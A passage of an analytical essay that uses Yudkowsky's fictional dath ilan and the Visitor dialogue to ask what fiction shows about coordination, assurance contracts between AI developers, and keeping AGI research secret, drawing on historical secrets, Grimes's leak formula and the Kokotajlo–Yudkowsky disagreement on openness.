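| Stipulation | What it contributes | What it leaves open for Earth |
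|---|---|---|
| The median person resembles Yudkowsky | Citizens understand economics and game theory | Whether the same institutions would work with the people Earth has |
| Children learn to see escaping bad equilibria as a virtue | Citizens want to do their part | Whether such lessons change behaviour when cheating pays |
| There is one world government | No country has to fear a rival | How rival countries could reach an agreement |
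| The Keepers are wise and honest | Citizens can follow advice that nobody explains | Who would notice if the Keepers were neither |
| Dath ilan has hidden its history | Its characters have little idea of how a badly coordinated society looks | How dath ilan became so well coordinated |

The 2014 version relied less on the first row. According to the speech, dath ilan had only "stumbled a bit farther" than Earth along the same path, and no single dramatic event had created it. Still, Yudkowsky's narrator expected one part of the journey to take Earth 200 years. Changing the population made the fifth step much harder to defend. One reader, who had thought of dath ilan as Earth with a few things gone differently, was sad to learn about its people's IQs. Another recalled a joke that the plan for a perfect revolution in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* starts with living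 on the moon and finding a sentient computer.

The first reader later cheered up a little, reasoning that dath ilan shows what Earth might have become if it had started on the same course several centuries ago. That claim is about a different past, and it doesn't show how people living now could reach the same result.

For arguments about AI, dath ilan's world government matters most. The race models in the previous section involve rivals who fear each other, and dath ilan has no rival countries. Anyone who cites dath ilan to show that the United States and China could agree to slow down is therefore assuming the conclusion.

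Dath ilan also doesn't show how likely a well-coordinated world is. One reader asked what fraction of possible histories since the invention of fire would lead to a world like dath ilan rather than one like Earth. Another guessed about 10 percent, but with uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude, because people have observed only our own history.

### Answers that describe only results

Several readers enjoyed the 2021 questions and answers but also found them frustrating. One complained that when people asked how dath ilan solves some problem, Yudkowsky often replied in effect that its people are good at economics, or that everybody would notice the problem and fix it. The reader objected that these problems are hard and that making them sound easy doesn't solve them, and would have preferred him to say he had no idea how dath ilan does it.

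Another reader explained that such answers come easily because it is simpler to say what a complex system should achieve than how it would achieve it. Replacing juries with expert detectives, for example, is an obvious reform of criminal trials, but detectives rarely find out for certain whether the people they helped convict were guilty. They could spend a career trusting weak evidence without being corrected. Juries may have survived partly because they are harder to corrupt or mislead in such ways. A storyteller can avoid these problems by stipulating that the detectives reach the right verdicts.

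The same reader doubted that intelligence would help much. If everyone who works on approving new medicines in the United States became cleverer, the reader argued, officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would catch more errors in companies' applications, but the companies would also make fewer errors and hide the remaining ones better. Everyone would do the same job more skilfully, and patients would wait as long as before. Someone else replied that a cleverer public would realise that delays also kill people, so officials could no longer defend slow approvals as a way of protecting the public.

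Both readers could be right about different problems. Some bad equilibria last because voters misunderstand them, and cleverer voters would help with those. Cleverness would not save the lake in *Meditations on Moloch*, though, because Steve already understands the problem when he switches off his filter.

The Keepers raise a similar difficulty. Dath ilan relies on prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if the government adopts some policy. In one story Kwa quotes, a dath ilani admits that whatever the Keepers bet against mostly doesn't get done, and that corrupt Keepers could use this to steer the whole civilization. Yudkowsky can stipulate that the Keepers are honest, but a real government that created such a group would need a way to check.

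### The Visitor in *Inadequate Equilibria*

Yudkowsky used another outsider in *Inadequate Equilibria*, his 2017 book about why institutions fail. *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)* is the second half of a dialogue in which a Visitor from a better-run world questions Cecie, a cynical economist, and Simplicio, who blames most failures on stupid or wicked people. They discuss how American hospitals used soybean oil as the fat in intravenous feeding for babies who could not digest food. Yudkowsky cites a trial of babies with liver damage in which 37 percent of those given soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9 percent of those given fish oil. The Visitor keeps asking why nobody stops this.

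The Visitor's world is as idealised as dath ilan, but the Visitor mostly asks questions. Cecie's answers are about Earth, so readers can check them. One answer shows how intelligent people can get stuck. Suppose investors widely believe that successful founders have red hair. A new company needs several rounds of investment to survive, so an early investor who thinks the belief is silly must still consider whether later investors hold it. If they do, a company with a blonde founder will run out of money, however good it is. The later investors may also think the belief is silly and worry only about the investors who come after them. The Visitor asks whether everyone couldn't say this aloud together and stop acting on the belief. Cecie replies that even if most investors understand the problem, they may believe that most others don't, and the result will be much the same.

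The Visitor also offers some mechanisms. Simplicio objects that if hospitals rewarded doctors for high survival rates, doctors would turn away the sickest patients. In the Visitor's world, some specialists predict each patient's chances and others treat the patient. Hospitals rate the predictors on accuracy and the treating specialists on how patients do compared with the predictions, while a third party records the outcomes. This is the kind of answer that readers of the 2021 post wanted. A critic can look for a way to cheat, perhaps by asking what happens if a surgeon and a predictor are friends.

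Yudkowsky also has Cecie resist the inference that Earth could be better because the Visitor's world is. The Visitor asks why people can't "just get together and change everything". Cecie answers that they wouldn't know which reformers to trust, since people with bad plans can draw equally convincing diagrams. When Simplicio asks what the better way would be, she calls that a different and harder question, and adds, "There doesn't have to be a better way." The Visitor's astonishment at Earth's problems is not evidence that people there can solve them.

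In this case there was one within existing institutions. The FDA approved the fish-oil product in July 2018, eight months after the book came out.

### What the comparison is good for

Readers who defend dath ilan mostly say that it draws attention to options they had never considered. For example, few people wonder why their country has no test cities until they read about a country that has them. Wei Dai called this benefit fictional insight. *Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs*, a post about sudden improvements in coordination, includes dath ilan in the reading that helps people "begin to get a sense of what is possible".

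Some also value dath ilan for showing which of Earth's failures are avoidable. A real comparison shows this better where one exists. Cecie mentions that Europe had already approved the fish-oil product while American hospitals were still using soybean oil. That is enough to show that people with ordinary IQs could have avoided the American failure. Fiction has an advantage only for arrangements that no country has tried.

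One reader argued for untried arrangements by imagining the loss of an existing one, rather than by describing a fictional society. If ordinary insurance were banned worldwide, so that nobody could insure a house or a car, the world would be much worse. By the same reasoning, there may be other contracts just as useful that people have never adopted or invented. Like Greenblatt and Lifland's step from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp, this argument assumes that gains and losses are roughly symmetrical. But people may have adopted the most useful contracts first, in which case those still missing would add less than insurance did.

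An idea is much easier to judge once it is taken out of the fiction. Yudkowsky did this with dath ilan's movable homes. In *Movable Housing for Scalable Cities*, he argues that a new city struggles because it must compete from its first day with San Francisco, where so many people already live. If people could move large, comfortable houses between standard foundations, groups could more easily relocate together. A critic can then ask what it costs to move a large house without discussing how intelligent dath ilan's inhabitants are.

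### A contract that works without dath ilan

The Visitor's people have a custom for changing everything at once, which the Visitor's translation device renders as "Kickstarter". A reader of the dialogue pointed out that economists call such an arrangement an *assurance contract*. Each person promises to contribute if enough others promise too, and nobody is bound if too few do.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version well before anyone had heard of dath ilan. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, starts with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A townsman may refuse to help because he hopes to enjoy a dike that others build, or because he expects too few people to turn up and his work to be wasted. To separate these reasons, Tabarrok imagines that nobody in town would knowingly take advantage of the others,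 but that nobody knows this about anyone else. Each may still stay at home, and the town floods. So even citizens as virtuous as the dath ilani need some way to assure one another that they will help.

Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* supplies it by paying people who signed if the plan fails. Suppose ten people would each get 15 from a dike. An organiser asks each to sign a contract to pay 10. If all ten sign, the organiser collects 100 and builds the dike. If anyone declines, there is no dike, and everyone who signed gets their money back plus 1. One person's gains are then:

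| | All nine others sign | At least one other declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 15 − 10 = 5 | 1 |
| **Decline** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so each person should sign no matter what they expect the others to do. All ten sign, so the organiser never has to pay the bonus. If the dike costs less than 100 to build, the organiser makes a profit.

Without the bonus, the 1 in the table would be 0, and a person who expected someone else to decline would have no reason to sign. If signing took any effort, such as a walk to the town hall, that person would stay at home. Everyone signing and nobody signing would then both be equilibria, as in a trust dilemma. The bonus removes the equilibrium in which nobody signs, without requiring trust or unusual intelligence.

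It needs some assumptions. Suppose one of the ten would get only 8 from the dike. If the other nine sign, this person would lose 2 by signing, so they decline. The dike isn't built, and the organiser owes the others 9. The organiser could avoid this by requiring only nine signatures, but then anyone who expects the other nine to sign can decline and get the dike for free, gaining 15 instead of 5. Tabarrok shows that there are still equilibria in which exactly nine sign and the dike is built. But whether signing is best now depends on what the others do, and the ten must somehow settle who gets the dike without paying.

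Large groups make this harder. Tabarrok considers people whose private values for a good are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most profitable contract then requires about half of them to sign and succeeds only about half the time. The organiser's expected income, after paying any bonuses, depends on the chance that *exactly* the required number sign, because every signature is essential only in that case. With 100 people, that chance is about 8 percent, and his formula gives an expected income of about 2 from a good worth about 50 to the group. With 10,000 people, the expected income is about 20 from a good worth 5,000. Tabarrok wrote that profit grows in proportion to the number of people, but by his own formula it grows only with the square root of that number. The contract would be more promising for a handful of AI companies than for the population of a country.

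### Tests with real people

Economists have since tested refund bonuses in the laboratory, first in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017). Participants responded to the bonuses broadly as the theory predicts, though they deviated systematically in ways that fit a model in which people usually, but not always, pick the better option.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, ran an experiment that more closely resembled a fundraising website. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project. Each participant knew only their own value for it, which the experimenters drew at random from between 20 and 100. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so well-coordinated groups would have funded them all. Yet campaigns without a refund bonus often failed, typically by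 a large margin after a slow start.

In another version, anyone who pledged in the first minute got a bonus of 20 percent of their pledge if the campaign failed. The success rate rose by more than half. People kept pledging in the second minute, when they could no longer earn a bonus, apparently because they had seen others cooperate. Offering the bonus for the whole two minutes also helped, but it produced a rush of pledges at the end, and some campaigns narrowly missed their target. A 10 percent bonus worked less well than a 20 percent bonus.

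Signing was not a dominant strategy in this experiment, because participants chose how much to pledge and no single person was essential. The bonus still helped, which suggests that the idea can work without Tabarrok's strictest assumptions. But some campaigns failed even with the bonus, and participants never had to worry that the organiser might not pay.

A bonus may also help with Cecie's problem of knowing whom to trust. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that an organiser with a strong project can offer a bonus cheaply because the campaign will probably succeed, while someone with a weak project would expect to pay out. Investors can therefore learn something about a project's quality from the offer that they couldn't learn from a convincing diagram. The paper's experiment supports this.

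In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), Tabarrok summed up the laboratory results as "they work!" Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited, though economists have run a pilot field experiment with a related contract, meant to raise money for paying farmers to manage their land differently.

### A contract between AI developers

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each gets 3 if both are cautious and 1 if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 4. Suppose a foundation offers them a contract that binds both to caution if both sign. If only one signs, neither is bound, and the foundation pays the signer 0.1. A developer that signs gets 3 if the other signs and 1.1 if it doesn't. A developer that declines gets 1 either way, because neither is bound and both race. Signing is therefore best whatever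 the other does. Under a conditional pledge like this, no developer has to slow down alone, which was the worry in the July 2026 employees' statement.

The contract fails if one developer values joint caution at less than 1 because it expects to win the race. That developer is like the townsman who would get only 8 from the dike. With more developers, the others could sign the contract without the one that refuses, but that developer would then be racing against rivals who had promised to go slowly.

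A larger difficulty is holding developers to the agreement after they sign it. A crowdfunding website can collect everyone's money at once, after which no contributor can withhold their share. A developer has to keep its promise every day, and on any day it could gain by racing in secret, since its payoff would still be 4 rather than 3. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok suggests that private groups could use such contracts to pay for bridges, harbours and canals, but that fleets and armies "may require different institutions". For AI developers, those institutions would have to include inspectors who could detect a secret training run and someone with the power to stop it.

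## Can a story show that a civilization could keep AI research secret?

In the fictional world of dath ilan, leaders hide AI research from nearly everyone for generations. This secrecy is official policy, whereas a secret training run by one of two developers with a contract would be cheating. One reader called the setting useful for thinking about how to improve the odds of making AI safe.

### How dath ilan hides AI

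In one of the later stories, the policy dates from a few generations before the main characters' time. The highest of the Keepers met the nine chief legislators in secret, and together they summoned 324 representatives to an emergency closed assembly. She told them that the universe had proved more dangerous than people had hoped, so civilization had to put much of its effort into surviving. It would have to slow or halt several major technologies and allow far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered before. About a fifth of the world's smart people, then and in future, would pretend to burn out or retire but join a secret project. The Keeper could have explained her reasons, but she thought it too risky until there was a system to stop the information from spreading.

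Ordinary citizens of dath ilan see only traces of the effort to keep AI research secret. The narrator of Yudkowsky's 2014 post recalls that nobody at home talked about machine intelligence, nanotechnology or engineered viruses, and that computers had stopped improving about ten years before he left. Yet one branch of decision theory, about agents that can modify themselves, got a surprising amount of publicity. He suspects that the AI developers were relying on this theory and wanted as many people as possible to look for mistakes in it. In the later stories, the Keepers also bet against teaching average children more computer science, saying only that voters would come to regret it. Dath ilan may have hidden its history as part of the same effort. The character Keltham doesn't know the reason, but some readers take the hints to mean that the aim was to make people forget what they knew about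 AI.

### The 97 percent

Only about a hundred people a year die for good in dath ilan. The rest go into cold storage, in the hope that a more powerful civilization will revive them. Prediction markets, in which the Keepers are allowed to trade, put the chance of revival at 97 percent. A character explains that such confidence is extraordinary for a forecast about the distant future. The Keepers apparently think they could make thirty such predictions and be wrong only once.

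A forum post says Yudkowsky confirmed that the figure means dath ilan would solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend, in 97 percent of worlds. An unaligned superintelligence would presumably leave nobody to revive the dead, so they would return only in worlds where dath ilan had solved alignment. In that case, dath ilan's chance of solving alignment must be at least as high as their chance of returning.

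The market price in the story is stipulated, so it reflects Yudkowsky's opinion rather than the bets of people who stood to lose money. In a 2021 discussion with AI researchers, he called Earth's situation "incredibly grim". Taken with that remark, the price suggests that he thinks people could solve alignment with enough time, talent and care.

The market price also leaks the existence of a secret. The character who explains the price guesses that it reflects some secret ability the Keepers could use if they had to, but he doesn't know what that ability is.

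### Would anyone notice?

One reader of the 2021 questions and answers did not see how a culture of transparency could hide a halt in chip progress. In a free market, whoever makes the fastest computers drives the others out of business, so progress stops only if every company stops, which is hard to miss.

Another reader replied that the average person on Earth hasn't heard of many ideas that could change the world either, such as breeding embryos for intelligence over several generations in a laboratory. The reader argued that in a culture whose intellectuals understood why they should not discuss such ideas in public, even people on the fringes would stop talking about them. This reader had considered the secrecy the least realistic part of dath ilan until they thought it through.

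The objection is mainly about the halt, which anyone who buys a computer can discover. The reply is about the reason for the halt, which trained people might keep to themselves if they guessed it. So dath ilan could halt openly and keep the reason secret, which is close to what the narrator describes. But someone would still have to stop the chipmakers, and an engineer who doesn't know the reason for a limit has little motive to respect it except fear of getting caught. The halt therefore depends heavily on the new surveillance, which the stories stipulate works.

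### A story against the story

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *dark ilan*, a comic piece of fan fiction, uses dath ilan's own details to attack the official reason for hiding history. Vellam, a former cheese inspector of average intelligence, has worked out that the authorities are hiding AI research. He now lives in the secret laboratory, where he tells a Keeper that the concealed history makes no sense:

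1. Dath ilan openly uses machine learning in self-driving cars and trading programs. These are much bigger hints that a thinking machine is possible than knowing whether people discovered fire before farming.
2. The Keeper replies that the dangerous information is how fast computers improve, which history would reveal.
3. Vellam answers that this would justify hiding a century or two before the invention of the computer. The faster computers developed, the less history there is to hide.
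4. The Keeper mentions other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nanotechnology. Vellam doubts that anyone was engineering pandemics when people invented writing.

He is right that there is a second secret. The universe is full of unaligned superintelligences, people used to summon them with dark rites, and cats are as intelligent as humans. The authorities had to hide all of history because evidence of the superintelligences appears throughout it.

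Vellam's argument resembles the first part of Galileo's, because it uses only what the other side has already accepted. It refutes the claim that hiding the speed of computer progress is enough to explain why dath ilan hid *everything*. That doesn't make dath ilan impossible, since Yudkowsky could add another reason. For example, if the authorities had hidden only the last two centuries, curious people would ask what began two centuries ago, and hiding everything avoids giving them that clue. This reason is only a guess, but one coherent reason is enough to make the setting possible.

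*Dark ilan* also can't show that secrecy would fail on Earth, because Brennan made up the evidence that Vellam finds, just as Yudkowsky made up the evidence that secrecy works. Like the story in which Arden's inspectors are too slow, it is most useful for finding the premise that matters. One in ten of the people in Brennan's laboratory worked out the AI secret for themselves, and Vellam waited two years to report it to the authorities. The secret survives because the people who discover it don't tell the public. Anyone applying dath ilan to Earth has to ask whether people here would also keep it from the public.

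### What happened to real secrets

Governments on Earth have hidden some very large projects, and what happened to them is better evidence than either story.

| Secret | People involved | How long it held | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | About 125,000 at its peak | Three years from the public, much less from the Soviet Union | Spies told Moscow, and the United States announced it after bombing Hiroshima in 1945 |
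| The halt in publishing research on nuclear fission | American and British physicists and journal editors | About two years | A Soviet physicist noticed that the papers had stopped |
| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park in Britain | About 9,000 at its peak | Until 1974, 29 years after the war | A former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published a book about it |
| The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 treaty | Up to 60,000, by some estimates | About 16 years | A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 |
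| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | A small group | 27 years | GCHQ announced it in 1997, long after outsiders had found it independently |

Bletchley Park is the most encouraging precedent for dath ilan's secrecy. After the war, thousands of people who had worked there did not tell even their families what they had done. Most had known only their own part of the work, and they had grown used to silence during a war that nearly all of them wanted to win. Bletchley kept its secret from Germany and the British public, but not from the Soviet Union, because John Cairncross, who worked there, was passing decrypted messages to Moscow.

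The Manhattan Project had the same weakness. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president, but by then the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had been informing the Soviet Union from inside the Los Alamos laboratory. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew. A few informants were enough to expose the project to a rival, even though many of its workers were loyal. Dath ilan has no rival country to recruit informants, so its secrecy depends in large part on having a single world government.

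People can infer a secret from a sudden lack of publications. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library and found that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one, though spies had already told Moscow about the British project. Yudkowsky's narrator reasons similarly when he calls dath ilan's silence about AI "conspicuous in retrospect", but he makes the inference only after reaching Earth, where people talk about AI. Flyorov already knew the subject, as would many computer scientists in a world that had just stopped discussing AI.

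In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ worked out that two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and his colleagues had practical methods by 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret successfully, but this made little difference to the rest of the world, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California who knew nothing of it, published the idea in 1976. To prevent an invention, a civilization must keep its own researchers quiet and also stop other people from making it. Dath ilan tries to stop them by recruiting many of those most likely to succeed.

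The table can only include secrets that eventually came out, so it can't show how long secrets usually last. There may be a project of 50,000 people that has stayed hidden for a century. The cases do show that thousands of people can keep a secret for decades, but none shows a million people keeping one for generations.

### A formula for leaks

Dath ilan's project may be that large. The stories don't specify who counts as smart, but if the smart are the top 0.5% of a billion people, a fifth of that group is a million people.

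The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that a secret of a given size comes out. He wanted to show that beliefs such as a faked moon landing are untenable because too many people would have to keep quiet. Suppose *N* people know a secret, each has a probability *p* of leaking it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, and one leak is enough to expose it. If *N* stays constant, the chance *L* of exposure within *t* years is:

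> φ = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>
>
> L = 1 − e<sup>−φt</sup>

Here φ is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year, which Grimes uses as the yearly rate of exposure.

To estimate *p*, he took three exposed scandals and assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest estimate, about 4 leaks per million people per year, came from PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave nearly the same rate. A scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI gave a rate 60 times as high.

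With the lowest rate and a million people, the calculation is:

1. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − 0.00000409)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 1.7 percent.
2. So φ is about 0.983.
3. The chance of exposure within one year is 1 − e<sup>−0.983</sup>, or about 63 percent.
4. It reaches 95 percent after about three years.

The 63 percent is partly an artifact of how Grimes set up the formula. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year cannot exceed 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2 percent, even with a billion conspirators. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses a weekly leak rate instead. A conspiracy of a million people then has a 95 percent chance of exposure within about 40 weeks and a 98 percent chance within a year. The estimate is higher only because the unit of time changed, since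 each person is as likely to leak as before. Under either version, the secret would last a few years at most.

The original paper also contained a mistake about conspiracies that shrink as their members die. Grimes multiplied the current rate of exposure by all the time that had passed, when he should have added up the rates year by year. His curves for the total chance of exposure therefore rose and then fell, although, as the journalist Martin Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected, "You can't make a conspiracy secret again!" A contributor to PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), on the journal's website, pointed out that statisticians had published methods for changing probabilities as early as 1972. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication with an integral:

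> L = 1 − e<sup>−∫φ(t)dt</sup>

This makes no difference when the number of people is constant, so the result for a million people stands.

The estimate of *p* is a more serious problem. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that three exposed scandals cannot show how often secrets come out, because nobody can count the secrets that didn't. Leaving those out makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Another objection would mean that the estimate is too low. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as conspirators, including, as Robbins noted, the janitors. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, each of them was 100 times as likely to leak as Grimes estimated. Grimes accepted that his sample might be biased, but thought that his high headcounts more than made up for it. Nobody knows whether they do, because that depends on how many secrets are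 still hidden.

The historical cases give a rough check on the formula. At the lowest rate, Bletchley Park's 9,000 people would have had about a one in three chance of keeping their secret for 29 years, so it is unsurprising that they did. At the FBI rate, their chance would have been practically zero, so that rate can't apply to everyone. For 60,000 Soviet weapons workers over 16 years, even the lowest rate gives only a 3 percent chance. Perhaps most of them did not know what their work was for, which would fit Hagen's argument that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets.

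A leak doesn't always expose a secret, either. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed this for years. Hagen also points out that people have made apparent confessions about famous assassinations without settling anything, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a confession is true.

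Yudkowsky could reply that dath ilan's people are much more discreet than the NSA's. If their leak rate were a thousandth of Grimes's lowest estimate, a million of them would still have about a one in three chance of exposure over a century. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, their leak rate would have to be about 8,000 times lower than Grimes's estimate. But a leak matters less in dath ilan, because the person who hears it may keep quiet too. Readers who defended the story relied on this. Their defence rejects Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret, but no real population of that size has been shown to be an exception to that assumption.

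### The case against training AGI in secret

Yudkowsky doesn't think Earth could copy dath ilan, his fictional world that stopped all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base. When he mentioned this world in the 2021 discussion, he added that "Earth was never going to go down that route".

A company on Earth could keep a secret known to far fewer people. By Grimes's formula, a secret shared by 50 people has a 0.02 percent chance of being exposed within a year at his lowest leak rate, and about a 1.2 percent chance at the FBI rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, fears a secret of about this size, and he gave his reasons in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

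Kokotajlo estimated that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, while using it to build even more powerful systems, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. They would probably tell the White House, partly so that the president would treat any whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

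Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated, correctly, that it would not. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with less calculation and more speculation, because nobody has laws of cognition as reliable as the laws of physics. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. If they are right, they will have unprecedented power over everyone else and may be tempted to keep it.

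Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he thought openness would lead to an intense race, won by someone who cut corners. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out whatever the American public knew. He says the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, which is nearly right, though officials told a few congressional leaders about it in 1944 to secure funding.

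Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest AI systems can do, but he doesn't want companies to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it, because terrorists could get them. Companies would publish a "safety case" explaining why they believe they are not endangering people, and employees could criticise it in public without asking permission. Once a model passed an agreed score, its developer would have to report its best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access for testing. Kokotajlo estimates that all this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, which is a small part of what he proposes.

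### The case for restricting dangerous knowledge

Yudkowsky argued the other side in 2021. He expects the first careful developer of AGI to need time to make it safe, perhaps a couple of years, and worries that someone less careful will catch up before then. Researchers leave less time for this work whenever they publish. Rivals learn from a demonstration that something is possible and from a paper how to do it, and if code or a model is released, they can use it instead of building their own. Researchers publish because it earns them status and better pay, so he wanted AI companies to pay and promote people for discoveries that they keep secret. He also wanted small groups inside each company to keep their work from the rest of the company. If 150 employees know an idea, he expects that one of them will mention it over a beer or a spy will copy the code.

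He argued that waiting until AGI is obviously close would be too late, because nearly all the necessary ideas would be public by then. This supports keeping methods secret more strongly than it supports hiding how capable a system is or whether it is safe. A company could follow some of both men's advice by publishing its test results and safety case while keeping its training methods secret.

They would still disagree about announcements. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, one of the most useful facts about it. A company that announces AGI similarly tells its competitors that AGI is possible, even if it gives no details. Kokotajlo replies that the competitors who matter will already know. He may be right about China, but the Soviet weapons programme shows that a government can hide a huge project from rival intelligence services for years. One reader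 also asked him about *American* competitors and the makers of open models, who are unlikely to spy on a company as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. An announcement might tell them something China already knew.

This part of the disagreement depends on how competitors would respond to the news. If they are already racing as hard as they can, an announcement brings extra checking and does little harm. If they are holding back because they think AGI is years away, an announcement could start the race that Kokotajlo once feared. Secrecy has a similar danger, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves only if they can detect a rival's cheating soon enough to respond.

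The planners of dath ilan also seem to have wanted outside checking, if the narrator is right about why decision theory got so much publicity. They could publish decision theory without revealing its purpose because it was general enough to teach as its own subject. That approach would not work for most of the checking Kokotajlo wants, because outside researchers cannot test a particular model for deception unless someone tells them it exists.

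## Does writing a plan as a story show that the plan is feasible?

Kokotajlo first proposed openness for AI companies. In July 2026, he and five co-authors extended the idea to the whole world in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story in which the United States and China open their AI research to each other and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as feasible, so readers have to judge the story on whether real governments could carry it out.

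### What people can't do and what they won't do

In a 2012 article on political feasibility, the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguished hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule out any proposal that conflicts with them. Soft constraints are economic, institutional or cultural, such as an empty treasury or a suspicious public. They make a proposal harder to achieve but not impossible, and people can sometimes loosen them.

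An AI treaty that relied on detecting large training runs would face a hard constraint if those runs left no trace. A shortage of tested monitoring devices is a soft constraint, because engineers could build some. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research on such devices now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security, which would make more deals politically possible.

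Feasibility is a matter of degree. Lawford-Smith proposed measuring it by how likely an outcome would be if the people who could bring it about tried. A plan can be highly feasible by this measure and still be very unlikely to happen, because nobody is going to try it.

David Estlund, another philosopher, illustrates the difference with a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to stop. The man could stop but won't, and his selfishness doesn't excuse him. Similarly, "no president would ever do that" does not refute the claim that a president could or should negotiate with China. But the president's choice to refuse is an obstacle for everyone else, including campaigners who want negotiations and can't open them themselves.

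Gerald Gaus warned in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) against steering by a distant ideal. He pictured possible societies as a landscape in which better societies sit higher. The highest peak may be far away, and the path to it may lead down through valleys. People can judge nearby societies fairly well because those resemble their own, but their picture of the distant peak is unreliable. Someone who insists on heading for it may give up a sure improvement nearby and end up in a worse society.

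### Faults that a written scenario exposes

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes that anyone with an AI policy test it by trying to write a concrete, believable story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is still acting on their incentives. The essay lists six faults that this can expose.

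| Fault | Example | What the writer notices |
|---|---|---|
| An empty appeal to good values | "Democratic, multinational" development of AGI | There may be no actual arrangement behind the words |
| A bad analogy | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AGI could do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | Nobody has decided what the winner does before China catches up |
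| Optimistic assumptions | An international agreement on AI safety | Countries that were racing will look for ways out of it |
| Inconsistency | A pause that begins before anyone can verify it | The necessary technology is missing |
| Missing the main problem | Making AI companies liable for harm | Liability may do little once a company fears losing control of its AI but has a rival two months behind |

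The inconsistency was in the group's own drafts of *AI 2040*. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So it added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The discovery also changed the policies the group recommends for today.

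Like the first part of Galileo's argument, this revealed a conflict between things the authors already believed, without new data. But in a story, the author can make a research programme succeed just by writing that it does. Governments can learn from the added passage what to work on and when they would need the results, but not whether the work would succeed in time.

One reader objected that the test relies too much on incentives, because real leaders act on pride and whim. The reader expected that a televised insult from Xi Jinping would shift American policy a great deal without changing American interests. The AI Futures Project allows for such behaviour if the author gives an explicit reason. Even then, a story full of whims may be realistic but seem badly plotted.

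The group concedes that a plausible story isn't enough to make a policy good. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client shouldn't hire every builder who has a blueprint, but can safely turn away those who can't produce one.

### Why failure is stronger evidence than success

Suppose that one in ten ambitious AI plans is feasible. A capable author can write a convincing story for 90 percent of the feasible plans and 60 percent of the infeasible ones. These figures are only illustrative, but infeasible plans must often pass, since an author can choose what goes right. Out of 1,000 plans:

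| | Feasible | Infeasible | Share that is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Convincing story | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| No convincing story | 10 | 360 | 3% |

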